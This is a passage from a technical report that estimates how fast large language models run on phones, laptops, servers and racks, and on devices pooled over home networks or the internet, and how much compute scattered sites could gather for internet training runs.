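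When the machine reads a prompt, it processes many tokens together, so the limit is instead how fast it can do arithmetic, at about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Reading a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes Mistral Large 4 about 10¹⁶ FLOP. A rack of 72 GPUs could finish that in about a tenth of a second, but a small desktop computer sustaining 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need well over a minute before it wrote its first word.

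### Many conversations on one machine

A server can also work on a batch of conversations at once. For an ordinary model, it reads the weights a single time and produces one token for every conversation in the batch. This helps less with a mixture-of-experts model, because different tokens need different experts. With 21 conversations, if each token picks its experts evenly and independently, the share of the experts that the machine has to read is:

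1 − (124 ÷ 128)²¹ ≈ 49 percent

The server reads about 260 gigabytes of weights to write 21 tokens, or 12 gigabytes per token instead of 26. It also has to read each conversation's cache. At 100,000 tokens per conversation, that adds 35 gigabytes for each one, nearly three times the weights read per token.

The number of conversations a server can hold at once depends on the memory left after loading the model. Nvidia's server with eight B200 GPUs has 1,440 gigabytes. If 90 percent of that is usable and Mistral Large 4 takes 525 gigabytes, there is room for 21 conversations of 100,000 tokens or about 280 of 8,000. These counts assume that the new model's cache is as large as ApX's estimate for the old one, but it could be several times smaller. Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603-NVFP4* gives a launch command for a smaller model that uses a form of attention designed to compress the cache.

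That command also limits the two GPUs to 128 conversations at once. If those were H100s with 80 gigabytes each, the model's 60 gigabytes of weights would leave about half a gigabyte per conversation under the command's memory setting. That would be far too little for all 128 to use the full 262,144 tokens the command allows.

### From a phone to a rack

The table applies these rules to sites of six sizes. The hardware figures are Nvidia's ratings for the RTX 4090 card, DGX Spark desktop computer, B200 server and GB200 NVL72 rack, and typical values for a high-end phone and laptop. The speeds are calculated upper limits, so a reasonable guess for the actual speed in most rows is about half the figure shown.

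| Site | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Model at 4 bits | Conversations | Ceiling for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 12 GB | 70 GB/s | 5 W | Ministral 3 (3 billion) | 1 short | 47 tokens/s |
| Laptop | 128 GB | 500 GB/s | 100 W | Mistral Small 4 (119 billion) | 1 short | 170 tokens/s |
| Desktop with one card | 24 GB | 1,000 GB/s | 600 W | Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 1 short | 670 tokens/s |
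| Six small desktop computers | 768 GB | 270 GB/s each | 1.4 kW | Mistral Large 4 | 4 long | 4 tokens/s |
| Eight-GPU server | 1,440 GB | 64,000 GB/s | 14 kW | Mistral Large 4 | 21 long | 64 tokens/s |
| One rack | 13,400 GB | 576,000 GB/s | 130 kW | Mistral Large 4 | 327 long | 48 tokens/s |

"Long" means 100,000 tokens. NVIDIA lists the 3-billion-parameter Ministral in a family of small Mistral models that also includes 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) presents the laptop's model, which has 119 billion parameters, about 6 billion of them active. Mixture-of-experts models like this one suit machines with plenty of slow memory better than machines with a little fast memory. The 24-gigabyte card reads memory twice as fast as the laptop but can't hold this model.

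The six desktop computers have the opposite problem. They can hold a trillion-parameter model on less power than an electric kettle uses, but each must finish its own layers before passing the result to the next, so one conversation runs no faster than a single machine could read the whole model. The maximum is about 10 tokens per second with a short text. A single workstation can also hold a very large model in ordinary memory. Li and colleagues mention kTransformers, software that runs a 671-billion-parameter model on a machine with 382 gibibytes (410 gigabytes) of such memory.

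### Four devices on home Wi-Fi

Most homes don't have six matching computers with 128 gigabytes of memory each. Li and colleagues built prima.cpp for the devices people already own. They connected a MacBook with an M1 chip, a laptop with an RTX 3070, a desktop with an RTX 2080 Ti and a Huawei phone over ordinary Wi-Fi. The links carried 320 to 610 megabits per second, with 3 to 7 milliseconds of delay. Together the four devices had about 40 gigabytes of free memory, slightly too little for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 4 bits.

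The devices therefore had to read part of the model from disk for every token. Each device could save time by loading its next layers while the others compute, but this fails if it keeps loading after its memory is full. Suppose a device is responsible for six layers and has room for three. It loads the first three, then the fourth, which pushes out the first. By the time it has to compute, memory holds the last three layers, and it has to load the first ones again.

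Prima.cpp arranges the devices in a ring and sends each token around it several times. With six devices and a 36-layer model, each device could handle two layers per round, and three rounds would produce one token. Each device loads only the two layers it needs next, while the other five are busy. For the largest models, going around the ring more than once roughly halved the time per token.

A second program, Halda, decides how many layers each device gets and which of them run on its graphics card. It measures each device's processor, memory and disk, and drops any device that would slow the others down. For the two smallest models, it dropped every device except the desktop. The table compares the four devices running prima.cpp with the desktop alone running llama.cpp, the popular program on which prima.cpp is based.

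| Parameters | Desktop alone | Four devices |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 67 tokens/s | 67 tokens/s |
| 14 billion | 50 | 50 |
| 30 billion | 5.0 | 14 |
| 45 billion | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 60 billion | 0.13 | 2.1 |
| 70 billion | 0.10 | 1.5 |

The group helps most when the model is too large to fit on the desktop. At 70 billion parameters, the desktop alone took 10 seconds per token, while the group took 0.67 seconds. The group's output is still slower than most people read, and a 10,000-token answer from a reasoning model would take almost two hours.

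Li and colleagues also tried speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. This raised the 70-billion-parameter model's speed to 2.3 tokens per second. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 26 tokens per second, which would produce the same 10,000-token answer in about six and a half minutes.

The model was divided by layers because of the delay on Wi-Fi. Splitting each matrix between devices would require 160 exchanges per token for the 70-billion-parameter model. At the measured 150 milliseconds per exchange, communication alone would take 24 seconds per token.

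These are the developers' own measurements, and the system handled one request at a time. The tests also used a type of model that now looks like a poor choice for a home. The 70-billion-parameter Llama reads all its weights for each token, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B needs half as much memory and reads less than a twentieth as much. By the memory rule, Qwen would fit on the test's two graphics cards, which had about 20 gigabytes free between them, with a little room left for the cache. Since then, better small models have probably helped home users more than pooling devices could, although pooling still matters for anyone who wants a model several times larger.

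### How far behind the best models

A small site can only run models whose weights are available, which excludes the strongest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates the gap using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From January to about May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An estimate from October 2025 put the lag at three months.

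Some individual scores suggest a longer delay. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, still below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached five months earlier. The margins of error are several points wide, though, and one model is weak evidence about the average delay.

Edwards and Emberson point out that the gap is probably larger than their figure, because closed developers don't always release their most capable models. That matters more the longer a developer holds a model back for safety reasons.

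Models near the top of the open-weight rankings often have hundreds of billions of parameters, so this estimate applies to a site with a server. For a site with one graphics card, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a gaming card such as the RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost under $2,500, matched the best performance of 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, a version of Qwen3 with 31 billion parameters scored 53 on an Artificial Analysis index, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

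That study ends in August 2025, but newer scores fit it. Epoch AI gives 144.9 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of the 35-billion-parameter model in the tables above, released in February 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | 144.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 |

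The small model had passed a leading model from exactly a year before but not one from ten months before, so it was between ten months and a year behind. It scored nearly 12 points below the best closed model of its own month and 19 points above the original GPT-4. A household that kept such a model running through a blackout would have a far more capable model than any available to the public in early 2023.

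Epoch AI warns that the practical lag may be longer than benchmark scores suggest, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular tests. Heavy rounding and short working memory would lengthen the lag further for someone using a 24-gigabyte card.

### One copy or thousands

Running a model takes a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it. According to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, Mistral AI trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200s, and eight of the same chips can run it. Copying Mistral Large 4 to another site at 4 bits would take a little over 2 hours over a 500-megabit-per-second home connection.

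After that, each site runs without the others, which is a much stronger kind of independence than any method of training offers.

A single copy serves few people, however. Suppose a company wanted to keep 10,000 agents working at the same time, each with a conversation of 100,000 tokens. By the same arithmetic as in the table of sites, it would need:

| How the company places them | Machines | Power | Agents lost if one site fails |
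|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-GPU server per site | 477 servers | 6.8 MW | 21 |
| One rack per site | 31 racks | 4.0 MW | 327 |

The servers need about 70 percent more power than the racks because each server holds its own copy of the weights, which fills 40 percent of its usable memory, while one copy fills 4 percent of a rack's. At half the calculated ceiling, each agent would generate about 30 tokens per second on the servers and 24 in the racks.

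Both versions are small compared with a gigawatt campus, and either could spread over several synchronous grids. The company would still need to find a few hundred places that can each supply and cool 14 kilowatts, several times what a home normally draws. It would also need a separate commercial agreement with Mistral, which the license requires of anyone who offers the model as a service, according to News.at.

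Smaller sites are less suited to the job. To run 10,000 agents on groups of six desktop computers, the company would need 2,500 groups, or 15,000 machines. They would draw about 3.6 megawatts, no more than the racks, but each agent would write at most 4 tokens per second, and half that in practice. The agents would still run, at less than a tenth of their speed on the racks.

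## Running one model in pieces across the internet

A site that is too small for a full copy of a model can hold part of it and rely on other sites for the rest. Li and colleagues split a model this way across four devices in one home. Machines in different cities can do the same, but each token then requires several trips across the internet before the next one can start.

### What each token sends

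The usual method is layer splitting, which is pipeline parallelism without the backward pass. If six machines each hold a sixth of a model's layers, every token passes through all six in turn, and the sixth picks the next token and sends it to the first.

Each machine keeps the key-value cache for its own layers, so only the numbers for the newest token have to travel. If the model represents a token by 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes each, that is about 16 kilobytes, which a home line uploading at 60 megabits per second sends in about 2 milliseconds. The signal usually takes much longer than that to reach another city, so latency sets the pace. At 15 to 30 milliseconds per hop, the time for one token is:

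6 hops × 15 ms = 90 ms, or 11 tokens per second

6 hops × 30 ms = 180 ms, or 5.6 tokens per second

These are upper limits, because they leave out the time the machines spend computing.

Bandwidth matters more when the machines read a long prompt. The activations for 100,000 tokens come to 1.6 gigabytes, which takes over 3.5 minutes to send on the same home line. The software also has to avoid unnecessary exchanges between machines. *Pool GPUs to run larger models*, a page from the open-source computer-pooling program mesh-llm, reports cutting round trips per token from 558 to 8. At 30 milliseconds each, that reduces the delay from about 17 seconds per token to about a quarter of a second.

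### Petals and slower machines

The best-known early system was Petals, a network of volunteers' GPUs. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues used it to run Llama 2 70B and BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion parameters (*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, 2023). The user's computer converts tokens to numbers and back, and chooses a chain of servers to run the model's layers.

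The researchers varied the network while three T4 GPUs ran Llama 2 70B for one user:

| Bandwidth | Round-trip delay | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Mbps | under 5 ms | 2.29 |
| 100 Mbps | under 5 ms | 2.29 |
| 100 Mbps | 100 ms | 1.57 |

Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth had no effect, while the longer delay added 0.20 seconds to the time for each token. This is the expected increase, because a token makes four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds, from the user through three servers and back.

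In a more realistic test, Petals ran BLOOM at 0.83 tokens per second on 14 servers across Europe and North America. A single GPU that loaded the layers from ordinary memory for every token would have reached at most 0.18. Petals was useful in 2023, though slow. The Petals page *Run large language models at home, BitTorrent-style* still offers Llama 2, Falcon and BLOOM, but anyone with one good graphics card can now run a better model alone.

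Slow processors can limit speed far more than the network does. *Compute, Not the Wire* (2026) describes tests on a mix of consumer AMD and Apple hardware, in which four machines ran a 70-billion-parameter model at about 0.21 tokens per second, or 4.8 seconds per token. Four network hops of 30 milliseconds each would account for only 0.12 seconds of that. Letting the machines send results directly to one another removed a hop but was slightly slower. Mixture-of-experts models also lost coherence when split across machines, so software for this kind of hardware still has basic faults.

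### Several tokens per trip

With faster cards, the best way to raise the speed is speculative decoding, which Li and colleagues also tried in their home test. A small draft model guesses the next several words, and the chain checks them all in one trip. It keeps the guesses before the first wrong one and replaces that one with the large model's choice. If the draft model guesses "in the old town" and the large model would have written "in the old city", one trip produces four words instead of one.

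If the large model always picks its most likely token, the output is the same as if it had worked alone. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, a more complex rule for rejecting guesses preserves those probabilities. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) credits two research groups with inventing the technique independently and puts its usual speedup at two to three times.

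If each guess is right with probability p, the average number of tokens from a trip with four guesses is:

1 + p + p² + p³ + p⁴

At p = 0.8, this comes to about 3.4. The chain of six machines would then produce 19 to 37 tokens per second instead of 5.6 to 11, not counting the time for drafting and checking.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, write the saving as a pair of formulas. Here N is the number of machines, t₀ the computing time per token, t₁ the delay on each link and k the number of tokens accepted per trip:

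time for k tokens, one per trip = k × (t₀ + (N − 1) × t₁)

time for k tokens in a single trip = k × t₀ + (N − 1) × t₁

With six machines, 10 milliseconds of computing per token, 30 milliseconds per link and four accepted draft tokens, the time to generate all four falls from 640 to 190 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time for drafting and the return trip.

In the paper's tests, generation was up to 2.6 times as fast. Those tests used models with 8 billion parameters on data center GPUs joined by 100-gigabit links, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work over the internet. Part of the gain came from checking less important tokens less strictly, so the text is no longer exactly what the large model would generate. On a programming test, the loosest settings cut the score from 85 to 80 percent and barely changed the speed.

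### More conversations and shorter routes

A single conversation leaves the machines idle most of the time. If six machines each compute for 10 milliseconds and each hop takes 15, a token takes 150 milliseconds, and each machine works for 10 of them. Ideally, 15 conversations could share the chain, each at 6.7 tokens per second, for a total of 100. Petals showed a similar effect on ten RTX 3090 cards running BLOOM. One user got 1.65 tokens per second, while ten users got 1.17 each, about seven times as much in total.

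Some developers therefore give up on quick replies. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) presents BloomBee, which compresses the activations and uses speculative decoding to process large batches of text offline. It handled up to 1.76 times as much text as Petals and Helix, another system for scattered GPUs.

Shorter routes help both speed and volume. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallax*, divide the problem into two steps. Before any requests arrive, the software assigns layers to GPUs, keeping each copy of the model within one region and using as few machines per copy as possible. It chooses the number of copies k that gives the highest score:

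score = k^α ÷ (computing time + machines per copy × delay per hop)

A larger α favors running more copies, which serve more users, over shortening each user's wait. When a request arrives, the software finds the quickest path through the layers and can combine machines from different copies. The GPUs publish their current speeds and delays every second or two, so the software can route new requests around busy machines.

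The test used seven gaming cards (five RTX 5090s and two RTX 4090s) in several data centers, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds between machines. The cards ran Qwen3-32B, which is small enough to need only two or three of them per copy. On average, Parallax completed 1.58 times as many requests as HexGen, an earlier system, and in the best case 3.6 times as many. The paper also reports average response times of tens of milliseconds, which is too short for whole answers over links that slow, so the ratios are more trustworthy than the times.

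### A 744-billion-parameter model across six states

The developer leyten claims in *Shard*, a public code repository, that six RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards ran GLM-5.2 over the internet at about 30 tokens per second in June 2026. A seventh machine ran the draft model and held none of GLM-5.2's layers. According to vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026), GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active.

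| What leyten changed | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| One token per trip | 1.87 |
| Added a draft model | 1.99 |
| Last machine returns results directly | 2.94 |
| Several trips under way at once | 16.6 |
| Faster draft model | about 30 |

The memory requirement fits. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the weights take about 420 gigabytes, or 70 per card, and each card has 96.

A speed of 30 tokens per second is plausible too. Measured round trips between machines took 22 to 75 milliseconds, so one hop took about 11 to 37 milliseconds and a full circuit of seven hops took 77 to 262. One token per circuit would limit the speed to 4 to 13 tokens per second, so reaching 30 requires 2.3 to 8 tokens in the time one circuit takes. The software does this by sending new guesses before the earlier ones have come back. If a guess is wrong, the work on the guesses after it is wasted, so the speed should depend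 heavily on how predictable the text is.

The draft model's timings also fit the reported speeds. At first the model took 49.7 milliseconds per guess, which would limit the system to 20 tokens per second, and the system reached 16.6. After leyten cut the time to 13.1 milliseconds, the limit rose to 76.

For comparison, two posts on Nvidia's developer forum give speeds for machines in one place. *GLM-5.2 (unpruned) @ 200K context on 4× DGX Spark* reports 27 tokens per second on four small desktop computers, with speculative decoding. *GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10* reports 6.28 tokens per second on similar hardware with different software. Shard's cards are much faster than these computers, so a similar speed over the internet is believable.

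The developer's repository records the cards' identifiers, the network delays and a fingerprint of the run's output, but nobody else appears to have repeated the run. The result is also for a single conversation, whereas vLLM on 24 data center GPUs served about 700 requests of 8,000 tokens at once.

In a second run, three RTX 4090 gaming cards in different states ran gpt-oss-120B, a 120-billion-parameter model, at 28.8 tokens per second. Moving the machine with the draft model closer to the cards cut the circuit time from 174 to 102 milliseconds and raised the speed to about 40 tokens per second.

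Volunteers can't yet rely on Shard. Machines need a direct connection to the internet, which most home routers block by default, and recovery from failures is planned but not yet available. Each machine also has to decrypt the activations it processes, which could reveal some of the user's text, and leyten calls this the project's biggest unsolved problem.

The large model ran on six cards, including ones in Nevada, Utah, Texas, Minnesota and Missouri, so it probably drew power from all three of the US mainland's synchronous grids. Spreading the run across grids made it more fragile, because a blackout on any one of them would have stopped the conversation.

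### Splitting by experts

A mixture-of-experts model can also be split by expert. In each layer, the machine handling a conversation runs the shared parts itself, sends each token's activations to the machines that hold the chosen experts, and adds up their outputs. According to *Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2026), the traffic depends mainly on how many machines each token's activations must be sent to, because experts on the same machine can share one copy.

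Splitting a model by experts can require a network round trip in every layer. With 60 such layers and a 30-millisecond round trip, one token takes at least 1.8 seconds if every layer needs a remote expert. If the model is instead split by layers across six machines with the same delay, the minimum is 0.09 seconds.

One remedy is to keep the experts a site uses most on that site. *Accelerating Edge Inference for Distributed MoE Models with Latency-Optimized Expert Placement* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that particular tasks rely heavily on a few experts. When Mixtral, a model with eight experts per layer, did arithmetic, one expert handled most of the processing in the first layer. The paper's system, Prism, tracks which experts each server uses and re-evaluates their placement every five minutes.

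With DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 experts per layer, Prism's average response time was 6.63 seconds, compared with 9.56 seconds for the next-best method. With Mixtral, the improvement was only 3 percent. The test simulated three servers inside one machine and limited their bandwidth to 500 megabits per second, but the paper mentions no added delay. Over the internet, using remote experts would probably add more time than these results suggest.

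mesh-llm avoids remote experts altogether. Each computer holds all the shared parts of the model, the most important experts and a portion of the rest, then answers without contacting the others. The shared parts are small, about 20 of the 1,050 billion parameters in Mistral Large 4. A computer that works this way presumably has to make do with the experts it holds, so its answers come from a reduced model, and the project's page gives no measure of the lost quality. In return, each computer could keep answering if the others lost power.

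### When one piece is missing

A model split by layers works only if every piece is available. If six machines each work 99 percent of the time and fail independently, all six are up 0.99⁶ = 94.1 percent of the time. With two copies of each piece, a piece is missing only when both of its machines are down:

availability = (1 − 0.01²)⁶ = 99.94 percent

| Arrangement | Machines | Available | Downtime per year |
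|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model on one machine | 1 | 99% | 3.7 days |
| Six pieces, no spares | 6 | 94.1% | 21 days |
| Two separate chains of six | 12 | 99.66% | 30 hours |
| Two copies of each piece, combined freely | 12 | 99.94% | 5 hours |

Splitting a model across machines without spare copies makes it easier to stop than running it on one machine. Spare copies help most when the software can combine machines from different chains, as Petals and Parallax do.

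The calculation fails if both copies of even one piece share a power supply. The whole system is then available less than 99 percent of the time, however well the developer has placed the other pieces. Switching off two of the 12 machines at random would remove both copies of a piece only about 9 percent of the time, but someone who knew where the pieces were could deliberately choose two machines that hold the same piece.

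A spare machine also needs the conversation so far, because the failed machine's cache is gone. In Petals, the user's computer keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage and resends it to the replacement. Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model by making one in a thousand exchanges fail. Over 1,024 tokens, Petals averaged 7.8 tokens per second, while a system that restarted after every failure averaged 0.5. Without failures, Petals was slower, at 10.7 tokens per second against the other system's 15.5.

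Recovery takes longer with large models and long conversations. At 60 megabits per second, resending the activations for 100,000 tokens would take over 3.5 minutes. If no spare machine held the missing piece of GLM-5.2, a replacement would first have to download about 70 gigabytes of weights, which would take 19 minutes at 500 megabits per second.

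## How much compute scattered sites could gather

The six cards that ran GLM-5.2 for one user would need centuries to train a leading model. Methods for training over the internet could probably handle models larger than Covenant-72B, but it is harder to say how many chips owners would lend to such a run, and for how long.

### Epoch AI's estimate of December 2025

Epoch AI found that the biggest internet training runs completed by the time of its analysis had used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the 5e26 it estimates for Grok 4. It put the largest active network, which Covenant AI used to train Covenant-72B, at about 9e17 FLOP per second. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could manage about 3e20, over 300 times as much.

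Epoch AI describes both speeds as effective, meaning reached in actual training, but the 9e17 looks more like the hardware's rated peak. Covenant-72B had about 24 active peers, and if each had the minimum of eight B200s, their combined peak was 24 × 8 × 5e15 = 9.6e17. At 30 percent of peak, the rate Epoch AI assumes for Atlanta, the network would have run at about 3e17, and Atlanta would be about 1,000 times faster.

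Internet training had been growing quickly. Epoch AI found a 600,000-fold increase in the size of runs since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest runs overall grew about fivefold a year. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5)

A 1,000-fold gap takes 5 years to close and a 2,000-fold gap takes 5.5 years, which is Epoch AI's figure. On that estimate, the gap would close in 2031.

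### Folding@home, Bitcoin and the world's chips

To judge how long the growth could last, Epoch AI looked at what scattered networks have gathered for other purposes. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend computers to simulate proteins, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak it reached 2.43e18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Over 100 days, that would give:

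2.43e18 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2e25 FLOP

The 2e25 FLOP that Folding@home could do in 100 days is about the compute used to train GPT-4 and over 40 times that used for Covenant-72B. The volunteer network would have to stay at its peak the whole time, though, and Epoch AI's rough sixfold penalty for 10,000 learners would reduce the total to the equivalent of about 3.5e24 FLOP in a single cluster, close to what DeepSeek-V3 used. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that the Atlanta site could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. At that rate, the site could do Folding@home's 100 days of work in about 31 hours.

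Bitcoin is a more promising comparison because its network pays people to take part. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's mining equipment, buildings and power connections at about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, which could complete a training run of 3e27 FLOP. The comparison is only about money, since mining chips cannot train a language model.

The filing behind Epoch AI's figure assumes that Bitcoin mining machines use 15 joules per trillion hashes. At the network's rate of 943 million trillion hashes per second, they would draw about 14 gigawatts. Filling those power connections with AI chips would cost well over $300 billion at the prices in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example. Bitcoin shows that payments can bring together a lot of scattered electricity, but AI chips cost far more per watt than mining machines.

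Finally, Epoch AI compares the largest site with the world's stock of AI chips. That site held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2 percent of the roughly 15.7 million that existed at the time, so most AI compute was already at other sites.

Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that the largest internet networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. The baseline for that range cannot be Covenant AI's 9e17, because Folding@home's peak is only 2.7 times as high. The range does fit a baseline of about 1e17, which is closer to the size of Prime Intellect's network.

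Allowing for longer runs, Epoch AI expects room for 50 to 5,000 times as much compute, enough for "3 to 6 years" of growth at the current rate. But at the current rate of 20-fold a year, networks would use up that room in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Epoch AI may have mistakenly used fourfold a year, the rate at which the gap with the largest runs is shrinking, since that rate gives 3 to 6 years. Correcting this strengthens its conclusion. Even if a network reached the top of the range in 2028, at about 3e27 FLOP, the largest runs would by then have grown nearly 100-fold, to about 5e28.

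### The same figures in late 2026

The stock of chips has grown a lot since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were probably running. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists shipments by company that add up to about 4.5 million for the last quarter of 2025. According to Epoch AI, quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, companies would have sold another 22 million in the first three quarters of 2026, and about 40 million should be running by the end of the year.

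A separate calculation gives a similar total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the 86 sites it tracked in September held about 44 percent of the world's AI compute. By late November Epoch AI tracked 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. If they all had as many chips per megawatt as the five largest, they would hold about 17 million H100-equivalents. Dividing that by the 44 percent share gives a world total of about 39 million.

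| Quantity | December 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips running (H100-equivalents) | 15.7 million | about 40 million (extrapolated) |
| Largest site (H100-equivalents) | about 300,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Largest site's share of the total | under 2% | about 4% |
| Largest internet run | 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP | 4.8e23 FLOP (Covenant-72B) |
| Largest run overall | 5e26 FLOP (Grok 4) | about 4e27 FLOP (extrapolated) |

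The largest site is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The newer data put its power capacity at an estimated 1,246 megawatts, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated earlier in November, still lists 946. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The figure for the largest run overall is based on the assumption that growth has continued at fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. Developers have published little that could confirm it, but the hardware for a run of that size exists. Colossus 2 could complete about 7.6e27 FLOP in 100 days at 30 percent of its peak speed.

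If the extrapolation is right, the largest runs now use about 9,000 times as much compute as internet training, up from about 1,000 times. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which finished 16 months before Covenant AI presented its model. Compute for internet training therefore grew a little under fivefold a year, no faster than compute for the largest runs. Pluralis's later runs were smaller, and 0G has not released results for its 107-billion-parameter model. If nobody has finished a larger internet run since March, growth over the two years since INTELLECT-1 has been less than threefold a year. If growth had stayed at 20-fold a year, an internet run of about 2.4e25 FLOP would have finished by now.

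### Why idle chips are hard to get

Epoch AI suggests that a significant share of the world's AI compute could be idle for long periods. In partial support, it estimates that large data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. If the same were true of all 40 million H100-equivalents, the unused capacity would equal 8 to 16 million, or 5 to 11 times Colossus 2. But chips under repair cannot train anything, and gaps of a few minutes between jobs are too short for a peer that needs 20 minutes for each round.

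A few companies also own most of the chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies can train across their own sites and don't need to lend chips to outsiders. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

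An owner with spare chips can usually rent them out. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceXAI's entire Colossus 1 site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Tight supply had raised hourly GPU prices by about 30 percent that year.

By a rough calculation, a network would have to pay about $270 million for a training run of Grok 4's size, with no profit for the owners. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a launch price of $34,000 for an H100, or about $0.97 an hour over four years of constant use. The chip and the equipment around it draw roughly 2 kilowatts, so electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $0.20 an hour. Finishing the run in 100 days takes about 97,000 H100s at 30 percent of their peak speed. The penalty for many learners would add to the bill, but newer chips are cheaper for the same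 work and might halve it.

The calculation also explains why owners sometimes accept much less. They have already paid for the hardware, so supplying an hour that nobody has booked costs them only about 20 cents. A network could rent such hours cheaply when demand was weak, but it would lose the chips as soon as someone offered more. Covenant AI paid its peers in tokens and still had fewer peers than it had planned for.

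### Home computers against a laboratory

The gaming computers people own may together have more computing power than any AI laboratory, as supporters of training at home sometimes argue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and Anthropic 1.19 million. By Nvidia's ratings, an RTX 4090 gaming card does about a third as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. Matching OpenAI would therefore take about 5.2 million such cards running day and night.

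Few gaming computers run day and night. If each were available for only four hours a day, the number would rise from 5.2 million to 31 million. Four hours is also less than the roughly seven that Pluralis's workers needed to catch up before they contributed fully. Running continuously at 600 watts each, the 5.2 million computers would draw about 3.1 gigawatts, compared with OpenAI's 1.9. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, each owner would spend about $86 a month on electricity.

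People have actually lent far fewer cards. Pluralis counted more than 1,700 consumer GPUs in its Node0 run. If all of them had been RTX 4090s, they would have equaled about 570 H100s, or one three-thousandth of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI's compute has also been growing about fourfold a year, much faster than people are likely to buy gaming cards.

### Whether internet training could catch up

Lidin and colleagues write that Covenant-72B points toward a future in which open participation is the default way to scale up training. The best argument for their view is the size of the chip stock. If the five largest owners still hold 71 percent of it, everyone else has about 12 million H100-equivalents. One percent of those could complete a run larger than Grok 4's in 100 days, not counting any efficiency lost by using many learners. The peers whose updates went into Covenant-72B had about 340 H100-equivalents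 on average, or 0.003 percent of the 12 million. One percent is a small share, but it is more than 300 times what network builders have had so far.

Epoch AI concludes that internet training is technically feasible at the largest scales but unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade, because small companies will not be able to gather enough compute. Developments since then support this conclusion. Epoch AI also expects internet runs "to not trail that far behind the frontier" as hardware improves, which is harder to reconcile with a gap of 1,000-fold or more. Even if internet training never catches up, each larger run increases the size of model that can be trained outside the reach of rules enforced through large data centers.

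The size of internet training runs through 2028 should help show which side is right. If these runs returned to 20-fold annual growth from Covenant-72B's size, one would reach about 1e25 FLOP by March 2027. That would take about 90 servers with eight B200s each for 100 days. Because this is only five or six times as many servers as Covenant-72B used, reaching that size would not prove much. Another year at that rate would require nearly 2,000 servers. If a network paid for that many and published benchmark results to match, that would be strong evidence for Lidin and colleagues. If the largest internet run in 2028 is still below 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI's view will look right.

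A fall in AI spending would help internet training by slowing the growth of the largest runs and leaving many owners with chips that nobody wanted to rent. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026 and sees no guarantee of rapid growth after that.

### Many sites with one owner

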